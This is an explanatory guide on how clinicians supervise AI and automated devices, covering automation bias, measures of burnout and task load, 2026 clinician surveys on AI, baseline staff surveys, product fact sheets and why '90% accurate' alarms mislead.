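# Clinician wellbeing and confidence when supervising AI and automation in clinical settings

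## What supervising AI and automation asks of a clinician

Hospitals and clinics use artificial intelligence (AI) and automated devices to draft notes, read scans, warn staff when patients are getting worse, and deliver drugs or breaths. A doctor, nurse or other staff member usually has to supervise, which means watching or checking the system's output, with the duty and the power to correct or stop it. An output may be a finding, a score, a recommendation, a draft or a physical action. Clinicians override an output when they act against it or halt an automated action.

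Anyone who prepares staff for this role needs to know whether they can do it well and how daily supervision affects them. Both depend a good deal on the kind of system.

### Four kinds of system

Some systems produce drafts for the clinician to review. An ambient scribe drafts the clinical note from the audio of a consultation, and similar software summarises a long record. Many of these products use a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text to write answers, summaries or advice in ordinary language. The clinician checks the draft against their memory of the visit, corrects it and signs it. A missing symptom is harder to notice than a wrong sentence because nothing in the draft points to the omission.

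Other systems offer findings or advice, which the clinician weighs alongside the rest of the evidence before deciding. For example, an image reader marks a suspected tumour on a scan, or an LLM assistant suggests a diagnosis. Software that generates specific clinical recommendations has an older name, clinical decision support system, which *Exploring Clinician Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Primary Care* (Bogdanffy, Mundzic and colleagues, 2026) also uses.

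A deterioration score combines vital signs and test results, and flags a patient when the estimated risk passes a threshold. Staff must then go to the patient and judge whether the warning is correct. They also have to monitor unflagged patients, since the score can miss someone who is deteriorating.

Some devices act unless somebody stops them. An infusion pump delivers a drug at the programmed rate, a ventilator moves air into the lungs, and a closed-loop anaesthesia system measures how deeply the patient is anaesthetised and adjusts the dose itself. Unlike a draft that waits for a clinician's signature, a pump set to the wrong rate keeps delivering the drug at that rate until someone intervenes.

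### Bainbridge's argument

Much of the thinking about supervising automation comes from process plants and cockpits. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation can make the human part of a job harder. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to monitor the system and take over when it fails. Taking over demands more skill than routine control because something has already gone wrong, yet an operator who has only been monitoring has had no practice. Physical skills fade without use, and knowledge becomes harder to recall. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could make up for this, because people would probably understand and remember little of it without practical exercises.

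The operator also loses an up-to-date understanding of what the process is doing. Manual operators might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build that understanding. An operator called in by an alarm has to act without it, much like an anaesthetist who walks in two hours into a closed-loop case.

Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments showing that even a highly motivated person can maintain effective visual attention for only about half an hour when monitoring a source on which little happens. An alarm can monitor instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators must also check that the automatic system is working well, even though the plant installed it because it does the job better than they do. Bainbridge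 thought they could at best judge whether its decisions look acceptable.

She also saw that automation can harm the operators, whose job is "very boring but very responsible" if they lack the skill to take over. At one plant, managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators switched the process to manual. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the most operator training. She suggested giving operators a short period of hands-on control in each shift or, if that wasn't possible, practice on a simulator.

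"Ironies of Automation" bases its argument on other people's studies, and none of its cases is clinical. The argument applies best to pumps, ventilators and closed-loop anaesthesia, where clinicians rarely have to intervene but must act quickly when they do. It applies less well to drafted notes, since a doctor who reviews thirty a day gets plenty of practice at reviewing, if not at writing. Bainbridge recognised that operators who face frequent alarms gain experience of the process in their ordinary work. Another of her examples is more worrying for busy systems. In a study by Ephrath, operators performed worse with computer help because they made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. Clinical studies of deskilling, rather than this analogy, would have to establish whether clinicians lose skills as her operators did.

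### Confidence, competence, trust and reliance

Self-rated confidence is how sure clinicians say they are that they can use and check a system. Competence is how well they do so when tested, for instance on cases containing planted errors. Health Education England's *Moving from trust to appropriate confidence* defines trust as a belief, typically all or nothing, that a product or system is reliable, and distinguishes it from trustworthiness, the quality of deserving that belief.

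Reliance is what the clinician does with an output. Reliance is calibrated when the clinician accepts correct outputs and rejects wrong ones. Calibration can fail in two ways. Automation bias is accepting a wrong output that the clinician's own judgment or the available evidence should have led them to reject. Under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring a correct output.

A test of calibrated reliance has to count right outputs accepted and wrong outputs rejected separately. Suppose a product is right in 90 cases out of 100. A clinician who accepts everything scores 90% for overall accuracy without catching any of the ten errors. One who rejects ten outputs at random catches, on average, one error and rejects nine good outputs.

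A nurse on a surgical ward might rate her confidence at nine out of ten after the supplier's demonstration of a new deterioration score. One evening she might see a patient who looks grey and is breathing fast, but whose score is low because nobody has entered a breathing rate since the morning. If she takes the low score as reassurance and moves on, she is confident but wrong, even though her questionnaire answers would have placed her among the best-prepared staff on the ward.

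Suppose the same nurse is in intensive care, where she has worked for years, and has to use an unfamiliar model of ventilator. She rates her confidence at three out of ten. She finds every planted fault in a simulation, but at the bedside she fetches a colleague before changing any setting, and on a night when no colleague is free she waits. On the surgical ward she needed to learn what the score does not measure, but here she has the knowledge and lacks confidence, so seeing her own test results might help her more than another lecture.

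### The 2022 NHS framework

*Understanding healthcare workers' confidence in AI*, an official report published in England in May 2022, recognises that confidence can be too high as well as too low. It came from the NHS AI Lab, set up to speed the safe adoption of AI in the health service, and Health Education England, then responsible for training the health service's workforce. Nix, Onisiforou and Painter (2022) reviewed the academic literature and interviewed healthcare workers, developers, regulators and academics. They left out staff in social and community care.

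Two of the framework's three layers, governance and implementation, affect whether a product deserves confidence at all. Governance covers regulation, evaluation, guidelines and liability. Implementation covers local matters such as leadership, computer systems and testing the product on the hospital's own patients. More confidence is welcome at both layers.

The aim changes at the third layer, clinical use. High confidence is not always desirable there, according to Health Education England's *A framework for understanding confidence in artificial intelligence (AI)*. A prediction from a trustworthy product may still deserve little confidence because it contradicts strong clinical evidence or because the case is unusual. A graph plots the clinician's actual confidence against the confidence the case warrants, and the ideal is the diagonal, where the two match. The clinician's attitudes, the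 clinical context, the product's design, its place in the workflow and cognitive biases can all make a clinician's confidence too high or too low.

This seems the right target, but it is hard to use at the bedside because nobody can look up the appropriate level for a particular patient. A trainer can only assess it over many cases, by checking whether the clinician accepted outputs more often when they turned out to be right. The word "confidence" is also ambiguous. In the framework it mostly means belief in the AI or its output, but Nix and colleagues also report interviewees who wanted staff to be confident in their own ability to use AI. A survey item such as "I feel confident about AI" could measure either.

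NHS AI Lab and Health Education England's *Understanding healthcare workers' confidence in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2022) predates the public release of ChatGPT by six months. Its interviewees named radiology, dermatology, ophthalmology and pathology as the leading fields, largely because image-reading AI suited them. The web edition lists its last review as April 2023 and its next as due in April 2024. A companion volume by the same organisations, *Developing healthcare workers' confidence in AI*, applied the report's framework to training, profiled different staff groups and suggested an educational approach. Health Education England has since become part of NHS England.

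### How researchers measure burnout and task load

Burnout is a syndrome of chronic work stress, mainly exhaustion and detachment from patients or colleagues. Task load is how demanding a clinician rates a piece of work on factors such as mental effort and time pressure. Researchers measure both by questionnaire, and the results depend on which questionnaire they use.

The usual standard for measuring burnout is the Maslach Burnout Inventory. Respondents rate 22 statements from 0 (never) to 6 (every day), and their ratings give separate scores for emotional exhaustion, depersonalization (a callous or detached view of other people) and personal accomplishment. In *Perceived Electronic Health Record Usability as a Predictor of Task Load*, Melnick, Harry and colleagues (2020) counted a physician as having a symptom of burnout at 27 or more on exhaustion or 10 or more on depersonalization. *Prevalence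 and predictors of burnout among Chinese medical postgraduates* sets the depersonalization cut-off at 13. In *Burnout in the staff of a chronic care hospital*, the share of 100 staff with high depersonalization was 11%, 26% or 32%, depending on which of three sets of cut-offs the researchers used.

Mind Garden, which publishes the Maslach Burnout Inventory, dropped the cut-off scores from its 2016 manual because they lacked diagnostic validity. *The Problem with Cut-Offs for the Maslach Burnout Inventory* (Mind Garden, 2018) explains that the old cut-offs split a reference population into thirds, so anyone in the top third counted as "high". The publisher now recommends five profiles, which separate, for example, an overextended person (exhausted only) from a burned-out one. Many studies still report the old cut-offs, and their percentages are best read as comparisons within a study.

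The Professional Fulfillment Index measures fulfilment at work as well as burnout. It has 16 items, each scored 0 to 4, and covers the previous two weeks, so it can register a recent change that the Maslach inventory, whose answers can reach back a year or more, may blur. Trockel, Bohman and colleagues (2017), in *A Brief Instrument to Assess Both Burnout and Professional Fulfillment in Physicians*, tested it on 250 physicians at one academic centre, three-quarters of them still in training. A mean of 1.33 or more on the ten burnout items counts as burnout, and a mean of 3.0 or more on the other six counts as fulfilment. Trockel and colleagues chose the burnout threshold partly for its agreement with the Maslach bands that the publisher had just withdrawn, so it is somewhat arbitrary too. Some later work rescales the scores to run from 0 to 10. *Academic Physician and Trainee Occupational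 Well-Being by Sexual and Gender Minority Status* gives a burnout threshold of 3.25, which corresponds to 1.30 on the original scale, so a doctor with a mean of exactly 1.3 would count as burned out under this threshold but not under the original one.

The Mini-Z is shorter still and looks more at the workplace. Its ten items give a total from 10 to 50. UCSF's *Filling Up Your Cup*, a workshop handout, calls 40 or more a joyful workplace. It treats 20 or more as good on each of two five-item subscales, one for support and one for work pace and stress from electronic records. A single item measures burnout by asking respondents to apply their own definition and pick one of five statements. *Trends in Insomnia, Burnout, and Functional Impairment among Health Care Providers* counts the third statement ("definitely burning out") or anything worse as high risk. A higher total is better, but a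 higher score on the burnout item means worse burnout. One item cannot separate exhaustion from detachment, and Mind Garden's *A message from the Maslach Burnout Inventory Authors* objects to single-item measures as imprecise, though Mind Garden publishes a longer, competing product.

Trockel and colleagues gave several of these measures to the same 250 doctors. The share classed as burned out was 49% on the full Maslach inventory, 41% on a two-item version, 39% on the Professional Fulfillment Index and 32% on the single item. A hospital that used different instruments before and after an AI launch could therefore record a large improvement even if burnout hadn't changed.

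Many studies measure task load with the NASA Task Load Index, which came out of aerospace research and has six scales. The physician task load score uses four of them (mental demand, physical demand, time pressure and effort), each scored from 0 to 100, for a maximum total of 400. It omits frustration and self-rated performance because, as Melnick and colleagues explain, answers to those two clustered with the burnout items and would have blurred the comparison between task load and burnout. The omission makes statistical sense, but it means the score doesn't measure the frustration that a poor AI product might well cause.

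The score has no standard cut-off. *Physician Task Load and the Risk of Burnout Among US Physicians* (Harry, Sinsky and colleagues, 2021) found a mean score of 260.9, and 33% lower odds of burnout for every 40 points lower a physician scored. In a group where 44% have a symptom of burnout, as in that survey, a 33% reduction in the odds would bring the figure to about 34%, if lower load were the cause. The survey cannot show that it is, because it was taken at one time and had a 17.1% response rate. Studies that use all six scales do set thresholds, but these differ. *Construction and evaluation of a predictive model for high mental workload risk*, a study of nurses, puts high risk at 65 out of 100, only because that was the average in earlier research, while *Factors influencing fatigue, mental workload and burnout among Chinese health care workers* classes scores from 61 to 80 as high.

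None of these questionnaires has an item on checking burden, meaning the time, attention and worry that go into verifying outputs. The physician task load score covers a whole typical working day, so an AI scribe could reduce typing and add checking without changing the score. To measure checking burden, researchers have to ask about it separately.

### How the parts may connect

The argument for preparing staff is that what clinicians understand about a product affects how they rely on it. That reliance, together with the workload, affects their wellbeing, and tired or frightened staff supervise worse, which in turn affects patients. This is plausible, but each step needs its own evidence.

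The measurement studies are suggestive at most. Melnick and colleagues found that physicians who rated their record software as easier to use reported lower task load, but usability explained only about 3% of the variation. Trockel and colleagues found that burned-out doctors reported more medical errors, by about half a standard deviation. Those doctors may have made more errors, remembered them more readily, or burned out partly because of them, and the errors were not specific to supervising AI. The evidence on fear is thinner still. Bogdanffy and colleagues combined 13 interview and discussion studies with 238 primary care clinicians, and found fear of errors and worry about legal liability among the themes. This shows that the fear exists, but not whether a frightened clinician checks more carefully, rejects good outputs to be safe, or stops using the product.

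A course that raises clinicians' quiz scores may therefore not change how much they rely on AI. Doctors who are less exhausted because they use an AI scribe may also read its drafts less closely.

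## Finding out how comfortable, informed and confident staff are

A hospital can't tell how a new product has affected its staff unless it knows how comfortable, informed and confident they were beforehand. It should therefore first run a baseline survey, before the system goes live and preferably before any training starts. The hospital should use the answers to decide what the training covers, who needs it most and whether the launch date is realistic.

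Three organisations ran large surveys of clinicians about AI in early 2026. Their results give a hospital a rough idea of what to expect, but can't replace its own baseline. They also show how much answers depend on the question asked.

### Three large surveys from 2026

Elsevier, a publisher that also sells decision-support tools, surveyed 2,757 doctors and nurses in 118 countries for *Clinician of the Future 2026* (2026) and found that 49% used AI for work. Rai reports in *Clinicians embrace AI tools, but hospitals lag on training, governance* that the survey ran between December 2025 and February 2026, and that only 37% of respondents called AI tools trustworthy and 32% said their organisation provided good AI training.

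Doctors used AI more than nurses did (57% against 41%). But Fierce Healthcare's *Docs more burned out, skeptical of AI than nurses, survey report finds* reports that only 18% of doctors rated their institution's AI training positively, compared with 46% of nurses. Elsevier's overall figure of 32% is the midpoint between the two professions and describes neither. Pooling the answers would give about 25%, because the sample in TechTarget's *Less than half of nurses are using AI, despite interest* is 2,065 physicians and 692 nurses. The midpoint fits the method HIT Consultant (2025) described for the previous year's edition of the survey, which counted doctors and nurses equally.

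The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covers 1,692 US physicians, who answered between 15 January and 2 February. Of these, 72% had at least one AI application in their practice, and another 9% were unsure which ones their practice offered. The headline claim that over 80% use AI at work combines the two groups. A chart in the report labels the combined 81% "any awareness or use", but in its press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, the association calls it use. The 2023 figure was 38%, but physicians had no "unsure" option that year, so it is fairer to compare that figure with 72%.

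In the same survey, 88% of physicians were at least mildly concerned about a loss of skills. While 70% were somewhat or very concerned about students and residents, only 28% were that concerned about themselves.

The third survey is Philips' *AI in practice* (2026). Philips, which sells medical equipment and software, commissioned the firm Vitreous World to run it. Between February and April 2026, Vitreous World questioned 2,011 doctors, nurses and physician assistants online, about 200 in each of ten countries. Of the respondents, 70% said training for AI tools at their organisation was unavailable, limited or inconsistent.

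Each sponsor has a stake in the results, since Elsevier and Philips have products to sell and the American Medical Association represents doctors. The percentages may still be right, but sponsors choose which ones to publicise and how to word them. In Elsevier's press release, *Global study of clinicians by Elsevier finds nurses being left out* (2026), 68% of clinicians "report insufficient AI training". Elsevier seems to have counted everyone who didn't rate the training as good, including anyone who was neutral. In the same release, 41% of nurses say their views rarely or never count in "AI decision-making", but the wording on Elsevier's page about the full report is "organizational decision-making", which is a different complaint.

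Clinicians who are interested in AI and have time to spare are probably more likely to answer a survey about it, which would inflate the figures for use and optimism. The American Medical Association doesn't give a response rate or say how it recruited its physicians. Philips quotes a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points overall and 6.9 for each country, but this covers only the chance variation in a random sample, not any bias from who chose to take part.

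### Why the surveys disagree

The three surveys' findings on training can all be true, although they seem to conflict. In the American survey, 73% of physicians had received some AI training, while most of Philips' respondents complained about the training provided and few of Elsevier's praised it. A doctor who watched a single one-hour webinar from a professional society counts as trained in the American survey, but may have no training available at work. Only 11% of the American physicians with any training said they had received a lot.

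Philips' question also combines three problems in one answer, although they need different solutions. For example, a hospital has to create a course if it has none, but only has to reschedule one that runs just on weekday mornings.

The American Medical Association showed physicians a list of 17 applications, including translation and chart summaries. A list reminds people of applications they might not have thought of as AI, which may partly explain why the Association found a higher rate of use (72%) than Elsevier found among doctors (57%), though Elsevier's doctors also come from many more countries. The share of clinicians worried about skill loss is 88% if it includes mild concern and concern about others' skills. In Philips' survey, 44% were worried about losing clinical skills through over-reliance on AI, and 28% of American physicians were at least somewhat concerned about their own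 skills.

People often answer questions about "AI tools" without it being clear which tools they mean. Among the clinicians in Elsevier's survey who used AI for work, 56% used general tools such as ChatGPT frequently or always, and 34% used clinical products that often. Many of them were presumably thinking of a chatbot when asked whether AI tools are trustworthy. The tool's supplier also matters. Among the American physicians, 71% were concerned about patient privacy with tools from outside their institution, compared with 42% for tools the institution provided.

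Results also differ by country, so a hospital in Leeds would learn little by comparing its staff with a global average. Rai gives the share who find AI tools trustworthy as 19% in the United States, 21% in the United Kingdom, 49% in China and 54% in Japan. In Philips' survey, 83% of Saudi clinicians and 50% of German clinicians turned to their own AI tools when those at work fell short.

Only 19% of the US clinicians Elsevier surveyed called AI tools trustworthy, but 76% of the physicians in the American Medical Association's survey said AI gave them an advantage in caring for patients. Rai treats the gap between use and trust as a growing disconnect, but it may be healthy. A person can find a tool useful and still check everything it produces, which is more or less what supervision requires. So a hospital shouldn't aim to raise its trust score.

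### What to ask

A hospital's own survey should name the product and explain in two or three sentences what it will do on the ward. Without this explanation, a question about confidence measures little more than a general attitude to technology. The table shows one way to survey staff about a new deterioration score.

| Topic | Example question | What the answer helps to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Which AI tools have you used for work in the past month, including your own chatbot account? | Where to start the teaching, and whether staff need rules on private tools |
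| Comfort | How comfortable would you be using this score as one piece of evidence? And if it called the emergency team by itself? | How much the system should do without a person |
| Knowledge | Ten questions about what the score can miss | Which limits to teach |
| Confidence to check | How sure are you that you would notice a wrong score? (0–10) | Who needs practice or reassurance, once read beside the knowledge score |
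| Confidence to override | How sure are you that you could act against the score at night, when a senior colleague agreed with it? (0–10) | Whether staff need more support or clearer authority |
| Fears | What worries you most about this system? | What managers must answer before the launch |

Checking and overriding need separate questions because a nurse may be certain that an output is wrong and still not feel able to override it. In Philips' survey, 58% of clinicians wanted support in checking the accuracy of AI recommendations, compared with 55% who wanted technical skills and 50% who wanted an understanding of legal liability.

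The question on comfort should specify how much the system does by itself. In Philips' survey, 83% were comfortable with documentation tools that supported their decisions and 11% with ones that acted independently. For diagnostic support, the figures were 88% and 3%. A question about comfort with AI in general would have missed this difference. However, the survey's third answer option combined "not comfortable" and "not relevant". A quarter of respondents chose it for surgical guidance systems, and it is unclear whether they were uncomfortable with the technology or didn't perform surgery.

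The question on fears works best with an open box followed by a short list, so that the list doesn't influence what people write. The list might include missing an error, being blamed for one, losing skills, extra work, and managers using the system to watch staff. The survey should also measure baseline burnout and task load with the questionnaires the hospital will repeat after the launch.

### Whom to ask, and how to split the answers

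The survey should go to everyone who will see or act on an output, and to those who supply the system's data, such as a healthcare assistant who records breathing rates. Agency staff, doctors who rotate every few months and people who work only nights are easy to forget. Managers' answers are a poor substitute for those of other staff. In Philips' survey, 63% of leaders thought their organisation was taking the right steps on AI, compared with 56% of other staff. Leaders were also more likely to say that AI had helped them catch or prevent potential errors several times in the past three months (44% against 34%).

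The hospital then has to split the answers by profession. Elsevier's results on training show how an average can hide very different views in two groups, and on most wards the average would mostly reflect the nurses' answers because they outnumber the doctors. The two professions also use the same product differently. A nurse may have to decide whether to call someone about an alert, and the doctor whether to change the treatment.

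Answers also vary with seniority. In the American Medical Association's survey, 35% of physicians with under ten years in practice were concerned about losing their own skills, compared with 21% of those with more than 30. *Clinician and computer*, an older study of doctors and skeletal X-rays, found that doctors in their first year after qualifying rated their general knowledge of AI at 3.63 on average, while the most senior group rated theirs at 4.94. Juniors may know less, or may be more modest. Either way, a ward average that comes mostly from consultants would hide the answers of juniors, who are often the ones on duty overnight.

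The reasons for splitting results by shift are more practical than statistical. Neither Philips nor the American Medical Association reports results by shift, although *Artificial intelligence literacy and influencing factors among clinical nurses in southeastern China* recorded how many night shifts each nurse worked in a month. Suppliers tend to give their demonstrations during the day, so night staff may know less about a product. They may also need to know more, because at night there are fewer colleagues to ask and probably nobody from the computer department.

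Splitting the results by profession, seniority and shift all at once leaves groups of two or three people, whom any colleague could identify. It is safer to look at each one separately and to withhold results for very small groups. Staff can use a code that only they know, so the hospital can link their later answers to their first ones without names. They are more likely to admit to fears if their manager sees only group results.

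The response rate matters as much as the answers. Suppose 40 of 100 staff reply and 32 of them say they are comfortable with the product. That is 80% of those who replied, but the share of all staff who are comfortable could be anywhere from 32% to 92%, because 60 people did not answer. Inviting staff a second time, and giving them time to answer during their shift, is usually more useful than adding questions.

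### Questionnaires on AI literacy and readiness

A hospital can use a published scale instead of writing every question itself. The scoping review *AI and algorithmic literacy among health workers* found that the Artificial Intelligence Literacy Scale was the most common one. People say how far they agree with 12 statements, three each on awareness, use, evaluation and ethics. Each answer scores 1 to 7, so totals run from 12 to 84. The Meta-Artificial Intelligence Literacy Scale has 34 items and also covers self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can manage a task.

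Readiness scales work in much the same way. *Inclusive Leadership, Psychological Safety, AI Readiness, and Nurses' AI Literacy* describes the Chinese version of the Medical Artificial Intelligence Readiness Scale, in which respondents rate 20 statements about cognition, capability, vision and ethics from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

Several newer scales are specifically for healthcare. For *The Scale for AI Literacy in Health Care Workers*, Ang, Ito and colleagues (2026) drew their topics from the literature and had four experts judge whether the statements covered them properly. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Literacy Scale for Nurses* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) focuses on systems that produce new text or images. For *Development of the nursing artificial intelligence readiness scale for nursing students*, Akçoban, Koca and Berşe (2026) recruited 416 students at one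 Turkish university and randomly split them into two groups. Because a pattern will nearly always fit the data it was found in, they used one group to find which statements belong together and the other to check that the grouping held.

Researchers usually also report Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer the different statements in a scale. The Artificial Intelligence Literacy Scale has an alpha of 0.83 out of a maximum of 1, and about 0.8 is respectable. But a scale can pass all of these checks without anyone finding out whether high scorers are good at supervising AI. For example, a nurse who overrates herself on every statement is still answering consistently.

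Such scales can still show which skills staff think they lack. In *Artificial intelligence literacy and associations with thriving at work among nurses*, 1,000 nurses in Anhui, China, completed the 12-item scale, and their mean score was 58.9, well above the midpoint of 48. But when the researchers grouped the nurses by their pattern of answers, one group had a basic awareness of AI but rated themselves lower on using it and evaluating its output. Those nurses would need practice more than another introduction to AI, and the total score alone wouldn't identify them.

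For a baseline, a published scale is probably best used as a short supplement, and only if the hospital wants to compare its results with published ones. No general scale can include a question about what happens to this deterioration score when a breathing rate is missing.

### Self-ratings and test results

*Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In* reviewed 76 studies that assessed participants' knowledge of AI. In 66 of them, participants rated their own knowledge, and only ten tested it. The tests covered what AI is and how people use it, so a doctor could get full marks without knowing anything about the AI product used on their ward.

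Staff can also be enthusiastic about AI without knowing much about it. *Conditional Acceptance and the Optimism–Knowledge Gap*, a review of Italian research, includes a survey of hospital physicians in which 98% believed AI would reduce medical errors, but only 15% rated their own knowledge of it as good. In *AI literacy as a potential mediator between attitude and self-efficacy*, 221 nurses in children's intensive care were very willing to use AI, but only 10.9% had received formal training. The review *Artificial intelligence in nursing* includes one of the few studies with a scored test, in which 349 Saudi nurses, lecturers and students averaged 7.37 out of 10. Those who knew more tended to have more favourable attitudes, with a correlation of 0.45, meaning attitudes and knowledge shared about a fifth of their variation.

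Outside AI, researchers have compared self-ratings and test results directly. *Diabetes Care Knowledge-Practice Gap Among Primary Healthcare Nurses in Saudi Arabia* tested 100 nurses and asked how confident they were in diabetes care. The correlation between knowledge and confidence was again modest (0.38 or 0.45, depending on the method). When the researchers divided the nurses at the middle of each measure, 13 were overconfident (high confidence, low knowledge) and 20 were underconfident.

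A third of the nurses were in a different half for confidence than for knowledge, so a manager who selected people for training by their confidence would often have picked the wrong ones. More nurses had high knowledge and low confidence than the reverse, but this doesn't show that nurses tend to underrate themselves. Dividing both measures at the middle almost forces those two groups to be the same size, whatever the nurses are like. They differ here only because 57 nurses were in the upper group for knowledge and 50 in the upper group for confidence, presumably because several tied at the dividing line. "High" knowledge also doesn't mean much here, since the middle score was 55.6% correct.

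*Self-perceived versus objectively measured competence in performing clinical practical procedures* found that final-year medical students who thought themselves more competent tended to do less well in the practical examination. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the students rated themselves on 14 procedures, only three of which were in the examination.

Neither study involved AI. Clinicians may find it harder to judge how well they supervise an AI product than how well they take blood, because a nurse who misses a vein finds out at once, but one who accepts a wrong score may never find out. Until someone compares clinicians' estimates of how well they supervise AI with their tested ability, a hospital has good reason to assume that confidence alone is weak evidence of competence.

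### Two wards with the same confidence

Suppose a hospital plans to introduce a deterioration score on two wards where staff have already seen the supplier's demonstration. In a survey, staff on each ward report an average confidence of 7.5 out of 10. The survey also includes ten questions about the product's limits, such as these: What does the score do if nobody has entered a breathing rate since the morning? Which patients did the developers leave out when they tested it? Can it allow for a drug that slows the heart? Roughly how many alerts in ten will be false? What should a nurse do if the score is low but the patient looks ill?

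The 24 staff on Ward 5 average 8.4 correct answers, and the 22 on Ward 6 average 4.8. A hospital that had asked only about confidence would have missed this difference.

The manager can let Ward 5 skip the introductory course. Its staff should move on to practice cases with planted errors, because knowing that a score ignores missing readings is easier than noticing a missing reading on a busy shift. She should still check individual results to find the few people who scored badly and anyone who scored well but has low confidence. Those in the second group may only need to see their results. If the practice cases go well, the launch can start on Ward 5.

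On Ward 6, the manager should postpone the launch and find out who got what wrong. She finds that the 13 day staff average 6.2 and the nine night staff 2.8, although both groups are equally confident. The supplier gave its demonstration at two in the afternoon, and the night staff heard about it from colleagues. The first session should therefore take place at night and cover the limits that most people missed, rather than AI in general. Each person should privately see their confidence rating beside their score. If the ward's average confidence then drops for a while, that is a reasonable response to the results, and the manager shouldn't try to persuade staff to feel more confident.

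The format of the test affects how she should read the results. With true-or-false questions, guessing alone would average five out of ten, so Ward 6's score would have shown no knowledge. Questions with four options and a "don't know" are better. She should count the "don't knows" separately from the wrong answers, because a nurse who realises she doesn't know something will probably ask somebody. If individual scores typically vary by about two points, two wards of this size could differ by a whole question through chance, but a gap of 3.6 is too large to explain that way.

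Before setting a new date, the manager should test Ward 6 staff again with different questions on the same limits, since they may remember the first answers without understanding them. If the night staff still do badly, the score can go live on Ward 5 alone while Ward 6 carries on with its usual observations.

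## Teaching staff what a product can and cannot do

The manager has to find out what the deterioration score misses before she can teach it to the night staff on Ward 6. Some of the answers are in the supplier's documents, but the hospital can get others only by running the product on its own patients and counting the errors.

### A fact sheet for each product

Health Education England's *Product-specific user training* lists 20 things that users of an AI product need to know or be able to do. They include the product's intended use, the patients it excludes, when it is more likely to be wrong, the harm that a false alarm or a miss could do, and how to respond when the output contradicts the clinician's judgment. The AI and Digital Regulations Service's *General staff training and product-specific user training for digital healthcare technologies*, from the UK medicines regulator and NHS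 England, adds information that the developer should supply, such as the size and make-up of the datasets behind the product and the product's results for different patient groups.

Neither list includes missing data, updates or breakdowns. Health Education England's *Defining the archetypes* covers updates and breakdowns, making retraining after an update and switching to a fall-back procedure part of particular people's jobs.

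The essentials fit on one page. Here is an example for an invented deterioration score.

| What staff need to know | Entry on the sheet | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Flags adults on general wards who may need urgent review. Not for children, pregnant women or patients at the end of life | Instructions for use |
| Patients in the tests | 41,000 admissions to three city hospitals. Very few patients over 85 | Instructions for use, model card, published studies |
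| Error rates | Flags 90% of patients who deteriorate, and 10% of those who don't | The same documents, then local validation |
| Alarms that are right on this ward | About one in six | Local validation |
| Typical failures | Scores too low in patients whose drugs slow the heart | Published studies, incident reports |
| Missing data | Assumes a normal breathing rate if nobody has entered one, and shows no warning | The supplier's engineers, then a trial with dummy records |
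| Last update | Lower alarm threshold since May, so more alarms | Release notes |
| When it is down | Return to the paper chart and four-hourly observations | The hospital's own plan |
| When you disagree | If the patient looks ill, call for help whatever the score | Hospital policy |

The instructions for use come with the device and state what the manufacturer intends it to do. A model card is a short summary of a model's training, testing, results and known limits. Local validation means running the product on data from the hospital's own patients and comparing its outputs with those patients' outcomes.

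Even an honest supplier can't fill in the whole sheet. It doesn't know how many patients deteriorate on a particular ward, so it can't say what share of alarms will be right there. It may also never have tested the product on patients like the ward's. In such cases the manager should write "unknown" instead of deleting the row, because a nurse looking after a 90-year-old ought to know that hardly anyone of that age was in the tests.

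Four of Health Education England's 20 requirements concern guidelines and liability. These matter, but a nurse with only ten minutes should focus on the requirements about failures and missing data.

### Why "90% accurate" misleads

Error rates are the hardest part of the sheet to teach, because the same product can perform very differently on two wards. Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom the product flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. Suppose both are 90%, and 1,000 patients pass through each of two wards, a surgical ward where 2% deteriorate and an admissions unit where 20% do.

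| | Surgical ward | Admissions unit |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 20 | 200 |
| Correct alarms | 18 | 180 |
| Missed patients | 2 | 20 |
| Patients who stay stable | 980 | 800 |
| False alarms | 98 | 80 |
| Stable patients with no alarm | 882 | 720 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 18 of 116 (16%) | 180 of 260 (69%) |
| Share of unflagged patients who deteriorate | 2 of 884 (0.2%) | 20 of 740 (2.7%) |

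The product is right about 900 of the 1,000 patients on each ward, so a supplier can truthfully call it 90% accurate on both. Most people who hear that figure probably expect nine in ten alarms to be right. With this product, that would be true only on a ward where half the patients deteriorate.

On the surgical ward, staff who expect nine in ten alarms to be correct will find that more than five in six are false. They may reasonably conclude that the score is broken, even though this many false alarms are expected from its error rates. They may then start ignoring every alarm, including those for the 18 patients it correctly flags.

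Staff on the admissions unit have the opposite problem. They expect about 26 false alarms among the 260 and get 80. The score still seems reliable at that rate, but there are enough false alarms to do harm if staff treat every alarm as a diagnosis. The unit also has ten times as many missed patients as the surgical ward. A patient without an alarm there is still at low risk, but at higher risk than one on the surgical ward.

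Another problem with overall accuracy is that a useless product can score well on it. A product that never sounded an alarm would be 98% accurate on the surgical ward.

The general formula for the share of alarms that are right is:

(sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Prevalence here means the share of patients who deteriorate. Few people will do this calculation on a night shift, but it is easier with odds. The alarm goes off for 90% of deteriorating patients and 10% of stable ones. Dividing 90 by 10 gives nine, so an alarm multiplies the odds of deterioration by nine. On the surgical ward, the odds rise from 1 to 49 to 9 to 49, or a 9 in 58 chance. On the admissions unit, they rise from 1 to 4 to 9 to 4, or a 9 in 13 chance. At a prevalence of 10%, the odds start at 1 to 9, so an alarm makes them even.

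Raising the product's specificity to 95% would cut the surgical ward's false alarms from 98 to 49, and 27% of alarms would be right. Raising its sensitivity to 100% would find the two missed patients but leave 98 false alarms, and only 17% of alarms would be right. A manager who wants fewer false alarms should therefore ask the supplier about specificity, and about how many more patients the product would miss if the hospital raised the alarm threshold.

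The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same on both wards, but they may differ. For example, patients on an admissions unit may be more obviously ill and so easier for the score to detect. Staff should check the calculation against a count of their own alarms, though an alarm can look false in that count because a nurse responded to it and the patient got better.

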